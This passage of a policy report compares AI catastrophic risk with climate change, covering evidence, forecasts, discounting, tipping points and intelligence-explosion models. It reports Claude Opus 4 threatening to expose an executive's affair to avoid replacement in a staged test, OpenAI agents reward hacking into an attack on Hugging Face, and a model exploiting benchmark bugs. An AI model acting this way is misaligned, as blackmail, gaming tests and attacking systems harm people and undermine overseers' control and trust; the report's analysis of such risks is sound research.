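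Also in 2025, Anthropic put models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. One of them, Claude Opus 4, discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and in 96 percent of runs it threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to reach its goal. The result shows that a model can do this, but not how often one would in ordinary use.

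The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened outside the laboratory, but people disagree about what it means. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, blame OpenAI. They say the company trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards, gave them seemingly impossible security tasks and left them running for weeks without enough supervision. They call the result reward hacking, which means completing a task in a way the designers didn't intend, and point out that even a robot vacuum cleaner can do it. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, a magazine that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, add that training had rewarded undetected cheating.

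These explanations of the cause are convincing, but they are less reassuring than Hattiangadi and colleagues suggest, because Hugging Face suffered the same attack whether or not the agents intended anything. And if a developer's carelessness was to blame, another developer could be careless too. But this attack was far from a permanent loss of control, and a single incident can't show how likely that is.

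The remaining evidence comes from growth models, which estimate how fast AI would improve if AI systems took over more of the research that improves them. As with f in the climate formula, a small change in the strength of this feedback can change the result completely, and researchers have measured it much less well than f. Even a perfect growth model would predict only how capable AI becomes, not whether it would be dangerous.

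### A field without a shared theory

Many AI safety researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic, a term the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used for the stage before researchers in a field share a basic theory or agree on how to test one.

Climate scientists have long been able to calculate the energy that enters and leaves the planet, predict how a change in CO2 will alter it, and compare the prediction with satellite measurements. Nobody can similarly calculate what goals an AI system will end up with from its training data and rewards. Betley's team discovered the effect of training on insecure code by accident while studying something else.

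Researchers also disagree about how to measure an AI system's goals. Some count how often it breaks rules in staged situations, while others read its written reasoning or look for patterns in its internal activity. If these methods give different answers, researchers have no independent way to tell which is right. People can even disagree about how to describe an event. Some call the Hugging Face attack an AI system going rogue, and others call it a software fault.

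The Breakthrough Journal writers go further and call the idea of misalignment "incoherent". They object that people use the word both when a model follows a harmful instruction, such as to make a bioweapon, and when it ignores one. This report answers that objection by keeping misuse separate from misalignment. They also object that people do not agree on what an AI system should want, which is harder to answer. But almost nobody wants a system that attacks other companies' computers during a test, so researchers can study clear failures without settling every disagreement about values.

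### Does ignorance make the risk larger?

Weitzman's reasoning suggests that weak science is a reason for more concern, because with thin evidence we have to assign more probability to extreme outcomes. A simple version of this argument applies to AI. If someone gives 95 percent weight to sceptics who say the risk is zero and 5 percent weight to experts who put it at 10 percent, their average estimate is 0.5 percent, or one in 200. To get a much lower estimate, they would have to be nearly certain that the worried experts are wrong.

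But this is less rigorous than Weitzman's theorem, which started from a bell curve and a set of observations. For AI, there is no agreed curve to start with and nobody has observed the outcome, so the answer depends mainly on whose opinions go into the average and how much weight each gets.

Hattiangadi and colleagues think the risk is "minuscule". They argue that a large risk depends on companies soon building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and that nobody knows how to do this. They criticise a forecast by Alan Chan and colleagues that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, because it doesn't rule out bottlenecks in areas such as hardware, data or basic ideas about intelligence.

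The bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt confident forecasts, but they don't make the risk tiny. If AGI needed five independent breakthroughs, each with a 60 percent chance, there would be about an 8 percent chance of getting all five. If nobody knows how to build AGI, it is also uncertain whether it is far away. Developers have often discovered their systems' new abilities only after training, so the lack of a precise plan is weak evidence that they will fail. An estimate close to zero is a confident forecast too, so it needs as much support as a high one.

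Others think there is no basis for any number. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton comes close to this view but gives a number anyway. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". The two statements are consistent if the number only expresses how worried he is, but it is not a measurement.

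Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that people who manage risks often have to use rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Before the accident, NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100. Price's rule is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. For a danger to the whole species, he suggests the limit for ignoring it should be at most one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

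Taken alone, this rule would let anyone stop anything by describing a big enough disaster, the same problem Nordhaus found in Weitzman's formula. Price accepts the point in principle but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the worried experts do not claim that the probability is tiny. That answer depends on the experts' judgment, which the surveys give reasons to doubt. Still, only extreme doubt would lower the estimated risk to one in ten million.

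The Breakthrough Journal writers want analysts to study specific routes to disaster instead of arguing over one overall probability. They discuss a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that tried to rule out ways AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world doesn't have enough usable warheads to kill everyone, but could not rule out AI secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The writers find the second result strange, since an AI able to take over factories on that scale might also be able to make more warheads. This kind of study can't produce a trustworthy probability, but it can show which outcomes run into physical limits, and critics can check each step.

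### Would the atmosphere catch fire?

In 1942, scientists working on the first atomic bomb wondered whether the explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it, and the first test went ahead in 1945. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* cites this as an example of the discipline that the AI debate lacks. It argues that we can infer little about how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be, and that people who warn of extinction should have to provide strong evidence.

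The physicists could work out whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they had a theory of nuclear reactions and had measured, or could estimate, the quantities in it. A later report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller gave a safety margin. They calculated that the air would lose at least 1.6 times as much energy as it gained at every temperature they considered, and that the margin would be this small only at temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the time could reach. No one can calculate a safety margin of this kind for an AI system.

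The scientists also took the danger seriously without proof that the air would burn. They set out to show that it wouldn't, and tested the bomb only afterwards. If AI developers did the same, they would have to make a convincing case for safety before they built a dangerous system, which is closer to what worried researchers want than to what Homeland Security Newswire recommends.

Even calculations based on good theory can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll and expected it to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. The force reached 15 million tonnes because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Toby Ord uses the case to argue that a calculation that rules out catastrophe is only as reliable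 as the people who make it, and that they should allow for their own mistakes.

### Experiments on AI systems

AI researchers have a big advantage over climate scientists, who have only one Earth and can't repeat a doubling of its CO2 to check the result. Developers can run copies of an AI system thousands of times in slightly different situations. They can also train two systems that differ in a single respect, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they removed text about dangerous biology from the training data. Researchers can look at every number inside a system, although they understand only a small part of what those numbers do.

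This means AI safety can probably become a better science, perhaps quite quickly. But an experiment on today's system may not apply to the next one, which will have different abilities and may be trained differently. The physics of CO2 doesn't change, so climate evidence adds up in a way that AI evidence often doesn't. And no one can safely test whether a system that could take control of the world would do so.

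The philosopher Eric Schliesser is pessimistic for a different reason. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (2026), he argues that people can't follow the steps inside modern AI systems quickly enough to act on what they find. He thinks that once AI systems build their successors, people would not catch a threat in time. He compares this with an eighteenth-century worry that the solar system might be unstable. Astronomers developed new mathematics and found that the solar system was more stable than they had feared. He doubts that any discovery could be as reassuring about AI, although a reliable way to read a system's goals from its parameters would come close.

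### Who assesses the evidence

The IPCC turns thousands of climate studies into statements that governments accept. According to Carbon Brief, it was founded in 1988 and had published five sets of assessment reports before the sixth began to appear in 2021. Its authors rate their confidence in the main findings on a standard scale, and governments approve the summary line by line. The process takes years and encourages cautious wording, but it makes it hard for any government to disown the results.

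The closest AI equivalent to the IPCC's reports is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and several international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It comes out every year, with shorter updates in between, because AI changes too fast for a cycle like the IPCC's. The report covers evidence on misuse and loss of control but gives no probability of catastrophe. It says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

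The United Nations General Assembly also set up its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members the following February, although the United States voted against the appointments. The members serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments, and the panel must summarize the evidence every year. Like the IPCC, it can inform policy but not prescribe it.

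A panel can only summarise what its field has found. In 1990, the IPCC's first report could give a range for the warming from doubled CO2 because scientists had agreed on the quantity to estimate and had been estimating it for over a decade. Neither AI body has a comparable quantity. They might help most by getting researchers to agree on definitions and tests, so that results from different laboratories can be compared and predictions can be proved wrong.

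### What weak science does to the borrowed arguments

The tail argument gives a reason to take the danger from AI seriously, since the evidence can't rule out the worst cases. It is much less useful for deciding how much to spend. In Weitzman's formula, the answer for climate change already depended heavily on λ, the value of avoiding a society's end, and for AI the probability of catastrophe is almost as uncertain as λ. Two careful people could put defensible numbers into the formula and get answers that differ a thousandfold.

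The precautionary argument becomes stronger because it doesn't need a probability, but it does need a believable way for the harm to happen, or it would forbid everything. Experiments and incidents provide evidence for the early steps toward an AI catastrophe, such as unintended behaviour that developers didn't foresee, but much less for the later steps.

The externality argument is weaker as an argument for taxing AI, because a tax requires an estimate of the harm. Climate economists can at least debate the damage from a tonne of CO2, even if their damage functions are weak at high temperatures. Making AI developers pay for harm after it happens doesn't require an estimate in advance, but it wouldn't work for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect.

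The budget argument still lacks a measurable quantity that tracks the danger from AI, though better science might one day supply one. The portfolio argument still makes sense when the odds are unknown, but dividing money between preventing a disaster and preparing for one becomes harder. Poor evidence also makes research a better investment, because an experiment that shows which AI dangers are real could keep large sums from being spent on the wrong defences.

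## How much does it matter that AI could move in years and climate in decades?

Better science about the danger from AI will help only if it comes before the danger does. The time available for action depends on how quickly a cause does harm and how quickly people recognise the harm and respond. Climate change builds up over decades, and governments have still struggled to keep up. AI could do harm within months, and lawmakers and diplomats don't work much faster than they did in 1992.

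### Ten years to warm, 23 years to agree

CO2 traps heat as soon as it enters the air, but the surface warms gradually because the oceans absorb much of the heat. Meanwhile, natural sinks remove some of the CO2, which weakens the effect. Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after carbon dioxide emission*, combined results from carbon-cycle and climate models to estimate when the warming from a single emission peaks. The median was 10.1 years after the emission, with a 90 percent range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. Warming from very large emissions peaks later, although most of it still comes early.

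Sea level responds much more slowly. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* estimates that the sea has risen about 23 cm since the start of the twentieth century, including 3.5 cm between 2015 and 2025. The deep ocean takes centuries to warm and ice sheets take centuries to melt, so the sea will keep rising long after temperatures stabilise. In 2021 the IPCC estimated a rise of 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5 °C.

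Scientists recognised the danger of climate change before most of the harm arrived. They began measuring CO2 in the air continuously in 1958, and in 1995 the IPCC concluded that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate.

The response took longer. After the 1992 convention, governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set binding limits only for richer countries and took effect in 2005 without the United States. The 2009 Copenhagen summit failed to produce a binding successor, and nearly every country finally promised some action in the 2015 Paris Agreement. By then the world was emitting over 50 percent more fossil CO2 a year than in 1992. Human-caused warming now grows by about 0.27 °C a decade, so another 23 years of talks would add about 0.6 °C at that rate. That would be very harmful, but much could still be saved.

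### No built-in delay for AI

Warming from an emission peaks about ten years later, but AI has no comparable delay. A criminal can misuse a model on the day of its release, and loss of control could happen even before that.

People can also notice harm from AI quickly. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, its agents probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company worked this out on 20 July. But that attack had an obvious victim, and outsiders find it much harder to notice gradual growth in ability, because developers use their best systems internally before selling them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

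The response to AI has also been slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than four years before its duties for the largest models took effect. ChatGPT came out during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that had barely covered them.

### Measuring the speed of AI progress

The best-known measure comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the system should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cyber security, and times them. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

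p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If k is 1, a system with a one-hour horizon has an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a four-hour one. The horizon measures task difficulty, and when AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

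In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected a mistake, which lowered the newest values, and later estimates of the recent doubling time were about four months. In two years, the horizon grows 13-fold if it doubles every 196 days, 64-fold if it doubles every four months, and nearly 300-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

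Forecasters have recently underestimated this trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had changed her mind, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she also warned that the measurement was getting noisy, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite, and in May it said that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating added to the noise. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, and its score depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

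Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the figures for how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

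### Benchmarks and real work

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

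Real work is harder for AI than a benchmark for a similar reason. It is messy and often has no automatic check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap between the forecasts and actual performance is growing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* partly supports Naam. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these four numbers, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50 percent horizon of a little under an hour in March and about two hours and twenty minutes in October. Both are far below the benchmark horizons, as Naam says, but the doubling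 time of about five months is close to METR's trend.

The same rough fit gives an 80 percent horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 17 minutes in October, hardly any progress. Which horizon matters depends on the danger. An AI system running a research programme alone would need to be reliable, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need to succeed only once.

### AI that speeds up its own development

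AI progress could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to measure this. According to The Indian Express, the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8), and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, though METR wasn't confident about this.

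These findings cover tasks with clear right answers, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable in a race, but withholding evidence also makes governments and the public slower to recognise a danger.

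According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, each new model does more of the work on its successor, so the successor arrives sooner. If this is right, people will have less time to check that one model is safe before it helps build the next.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Some AI safety researchers now think there is very little time before AI could cause a catastrophe. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as saying that an "intelligence explosion" now seems set for 2027. He means a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI ever faster. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls his view an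 outlier and says that most people in the AI safety community expect such risks in a few years.

Zvi Mowshowitz is somewhat less certain than Kokotajlo. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance that a system able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027 at slightly under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, but a company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast because it also helps attract staff and investors.

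The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects much slower progress. When the institute surveyed it in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could automate AI research long before it met that standard, so the 2028 and 2050 dates don't strictly contradict each other. The panel also answered before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

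If advanced AI arrives around 2050, as the slow forecasts suggest, much of the difference between AI and climate change disappears. Governments would have 24 years from 2026, about as long as it took to get from the 1992 climate convention to the Paris Agreement. If warming continues at its present rate, it will reach 2 °C at about the same time. Governments could then use treaties and prices much as they have for climate change, although AI that arrives late could still arrive suddenly.

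### Discounting harm in ten years and in a hundred

Economists discount future harm, meaning that they count it for less the further away it is. If the yearly discount rate is r, a harm t years away is divided by (1 + r)ᵗ. The right rate was the main dispute in climate economics after the Stern review of 2006. Economists usually build the rate from the formula

r = δ + η × g

where g is the growth of consumption and η is the same number as in Weitzman's formula, which sets how much less an extra unit is worth to richer people. The number δ (delta) discounts people's welfare merely because it comes later.

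Stern thought it was wrong to value people less for being born later, so he set δ at 0.1 percent, which allows only for the chance that humanity dies out. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3 percent, his discount rate was 1.4 percent. Nordhaus wanted the rate to match the returns people earn on investments, which gave an average of about 4 percent over the next century. He argued that with a lower rate, society could fund projects even when investing the money elsewhere would earn more and leave its descendants better off.

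The table shows what $1 trillion of future harm is worth today at each rate.

| Years until the harm | At 4% a year | At 1.4% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $676 billion | $870 billion | 1.3 |
| 25 | $375 billion | $706 billion | 1.9 |
| 100 | $20 billion | $249 billion | 13 |

Discounting reduces the present value of harm 100 years away by a factor of 50 at 4 percent a year and by a factor of 4 at 1.4 percent, so the choice of rate largely decides how much to spend on the climate. For harm ten years away, the factors are about 1.5 and 1.15. People who use Nordhaus's rate and people who use Stern's should therefore put similar values on preventing an AI catastrophe in the 2030s, differing by a factor of about 1.3, if they agree on its probability and size. Disagreements about the probability are far larger than that.

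The discount rate matters again if the loss never ends. Suppose a catastrophe in ten years costs $1 trillion in every year after that. The present value of those losses is about $17 trillion at a 4 percent discount rate and $62 trillion at 1.4 percent. Extinction is a loss of this kind if we count the people who would otherwise have lived, so the dispute over the rate makes little difference only when the calculation is limited to people now alive.

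### Who is harmed

Under climate policy, people pay now for benefits that go largely to later generations. The contrast with AI is easy to exaggerate. Katharine Ricke said in *CO2 warming effects felt just a decade after being emitted* (2014) that people alive today are very likely to benefit from the emissions they avoid. Still, someone who is 30 in 2026 would be 104 in 2100 and would miss most of the rise in sea level.

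Someone born in 1996 would be 32 in 2028 and 54 in 2050, so an AI catastrophe on either date would affect people who can now vote on how to prevent it. Self-interest is then enough reason to act, without any theory of what people owe to the unborn. But people alive today would also benefit from AI, and their interests differ. A seriously ill person might accept more risk for a faster cure than a healthy young parent would.

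### Which arguments need time to work

Resources concludes that efforts to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe must begin immediately, because some experts expect one within several years. That is sensible, but a short timeline also limits which efforts can work.

A short timeline weakens the externality argument most, because prices change behavior slowly. A coal plant can run for forty years, and a carbon tax mainly affects what its owner builds next. Solar power took more than a decade to become cheap. A tax on dangerous AI that started in 2027 would have little time to produce a safer design by 2028. But direct rules could work faster in AI than in energy, because developers replace their models every few months, so a rule for new models would soon cover most models in use.

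The budget argument is weaker still because a shared budget would need long negotiations, although treaties are sometimes quick. The Paris Agreement, for example, took effect less than a year after governments adopted it. The portfolio argument also loses some force under the fast forecasts because defences take time to build, though a leading developer's head start might provide some of that time.

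The tail argument is simpler if AI moves in years, because the time discount β in Weitzman's formula matters a great deal over two centuries but very little over ten years. The probability and λ are just as uncertain.

Speed strengthens the precautionary argument most. Climate scientists had nearly four decades of CO2 measurements before the IPCC's 1995 conclusion, and governments could adjust their policies as evidence came in. If the fast forecasts are right, AI researchers might see only a few more generations of models before the decisions that matter. They can run many experiments on each generation but can't observe its long-term effects. Mowshowitz warns equally against plans that need more time than a 2027 timeline would allow and plans that fail if the crucial events come later. Measures that governments can impose quickly and lift easily, such as a temporary limit on new training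 runs, come closest to avoiding both problems.

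## Do climate tipping points resemble sudden changes in AI capability and control?

The forecasts in the previous section assume that trends continue, but they may not. Climate scientists worry about tipping points, thresholds past which a system's own feedbacks carry it to a different state. People use similar language about abilities that appear suddenly as AI models grow, AI research that speeds itself up, and loss of control over AI. Sudden abilities lack the feedback that defines a tipping point. Self-accelerating research would have that feedback, and loss of control might, but nobody has measured either threshold.

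### A simple model of tipping

Let x describe the state of a system and h the outside push on it, and suppose that x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

With no push (h = 0), the system can rest at x = −1 or x = 1. Both states are stable, so the system returns to them after a small disturbance. It can also balance at x = 0, but this point is unstable, so any small disturbance moves the system away. If the system starts at −1 and h slowly rises, its resting point moves up, reaching −0.79 when h is 0.3, while the unstable point moves down towards it. At h = 0.385 the two points meet and disappear, and the system moves to the only stable state left, at about x = 1.15.

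Lowering h to 0.3 again doesn't return the system to the lower state, because the upper state still exists at that value. The system returns only if h falls below −0.385. Mathematicians call the threshold a fold bifurcation and this dependence on history hysteresis.

The jump also takes time. With h at 0.40, just past the threshold, the system needs about 19 units of time to get from −1 to 1, compared with about 6 at 0.50. When h is barely past the threshold, the system stays near its old state for a while, so lowering h quickly can still prevent the jump.

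### Ice sheets, corals and the Atlantic

For the Greenland ice sheet, x stands for how much ice has melted and h for global warming. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* that this feedback takes over at about 1.5 °C of warming. But the ice sheet grows to its full size only when warming is below about 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Between those temperatures, a full ice sheet can survive, but a lost one would not fully grow back. This is the hysteresis in the simple model.

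The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. Rain and melting ice add fresh water (h) to the North Atlantic. This makes the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks and the current weakens. A weaker current brings less salt, which makes the surface water even lighter.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated thresholds and transition times for 16 parts of the climate system, including these.

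| Part of the climate system | Threshold (range) | Time to change state (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C (1 to 2) | about 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8 to 3) | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1 to 3) | 2,000 years (500 to 13,000) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2 to 6) | 100 years (50 to 200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 °C (1.4 to 8) | 50 years (15 to 300) |
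| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 °C (4.5 to 8.7) | 20 years (10 to 100) |

The ranges are wide, and the evidence for some thresholds is contested. One model that couples Greenland's ice to the atmosphere showed no collapse threshold. Most of the transitions take decades to millennia, so one generation could commit the world to losing an ice sheet that would still exist many generations later. Armstrong McKay (2022), in an explainer with the same title as the paper, adds that temperatures would have to stay above the ice sheets' thresholds for a few decades before the sheets tipped, which leaves some room for a temporary overshoot.

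*Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025), which accompanies the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, lowers the central estimate of the tipping point for corals to 1.2 °C and puts current warming at about 1.35 °C, already above that estimate. According to Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* (2025), the report's scientists consider it virtually certain that all warm-water reefs will pass a point of no return even if warming stops at 1.5 °C.

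Newer studies give mixed evidence on whether the Atlantic circulation could collapse. In 2024 René van Westen and colleagues slowly added fresh water to a full climate model until the circulation collapsed. Earlier work had mostly shown this in simpler models. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues ran 34 models under extreme warming or extreme additions of fresh water. The current weakened greatly but did not stop completely, because winds in the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water up. Later that year Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked at simulations that continue past 2100. The deep sinking of water shut down in 70 percent of the high-emission runs and 25 percent of the low-emission runs.

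A tipping point needs a feedback in which each change causes a further change at least as large. When Arctic summer sea ice melts, darker water absorbs more heat and melts more ice, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues found that this effect is too weak to keep going by itself, so the ice shrinks roughly in step with emissions. Global warming as a whole doesn't meet the condition either, and Armstrong McKay expects human emissions to keep determining how far it goes even if the world passes several regional thresholds.

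### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the word "emergent" for abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, a developer could scale up a harmless model slightly and get a dangerous one.

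Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a test gives credit only when all ten digits of an answer are right, a model that gets each digit right half the time passes about once in a thousand tries. At 80 percent accuracy per digit it passes 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it passes 60 percent of the time, so steady gains in accuracy can look like a sudden jump in the score. They found that over 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures, and that the jumps they examined disappeared under smoother measures.

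Later evidence supports a position between the two. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their error at predicting text fell below a certain value, even when performance was scored on a continuous scale. But Charlie Snell and colleagues found the same year that briefly training smaller models on a task could sometimes predict such a jump in models trained with up to four times as much compute. The steady growth in task length described in the previous section is also evidence against frequent large leaps in overall ability.

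Schaeffer's reply implies that jumps in capability are more predictable, but they can still be dangerous. An attack on a power grid may require ten steps to all succeed, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the people who depend on the grid. A moderate gain in reliability per step could take a model from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding.

Even a real jump of this kind would not be a tipping point, because the new ability doesn't strengthen itself and a developer who went back to the smaller model would lose it.

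### AI research that speeds itself up

An intelligence explosion would involve a real feedback loop, because AI systems would help build better ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The paper focuses on software because developers can deploy a better program almost immediately, while new chips take years.

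Their model describes the quality of AI software, A, and the effective research effort, E:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research and the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality A, research effort E does too. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises when λ is larger than β. Economists usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, the percentage gain in software quality from each 1% increase in research effort. At r = 2, doubling the effort eventually quadruples software quality.

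Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the underlying numbers gives an r of about 1.4. With that r, if software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes about 24 percent less time than the one before. The table compares this r with lower values, using the same β.

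| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.6 | 31 percent longer | about 12½ years |
| 1 | the same | about 3½ years |
| about 1.4 | 24 percent shorter | about 17 months |

At the end of those 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The estimates are too uncertain to show which row applies. For two of the three research areas, the 90 percent range extends below 1, and in one it runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Developers were also buying far more chips during the period the data cover, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from the chips, which would make the estimate of r too high. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting people who published papers, and most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main phase of training, which could make r too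 low.

An r above 1 produces an explosion only if AI has taken over nearly all the research and nothing else holds it back. The most discussed obstacle is a shortage of chips, which researchers need to test ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the outcome depends on whether more research labour can make up for limited computing power. If it can't, software alone produces an explosion only under conditions in which human researchers alone could have produced one, and there is no historical reason to expect those conditions. The paper's attempt to measure this substitution was inconclusive.

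Work that only people can do is another obstacle to a sudden jump in AI capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes two ways better software helps research: it gets more AI labour out of the same chips, and it shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. The weaker of these effects limits progress, so many cheap AI researchers may achieve little if they are all waiting for human decisions.

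### Has the loop become self-sustaining?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close the loop was to sustaining itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Making training 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by about 6.5 points. For the loop to accelerate without more people or chips, those 6.5 points would have to make research roughly 2.7 times as productive, a gain of about 15 percent per point.

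Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, a gain of 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be growing. Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

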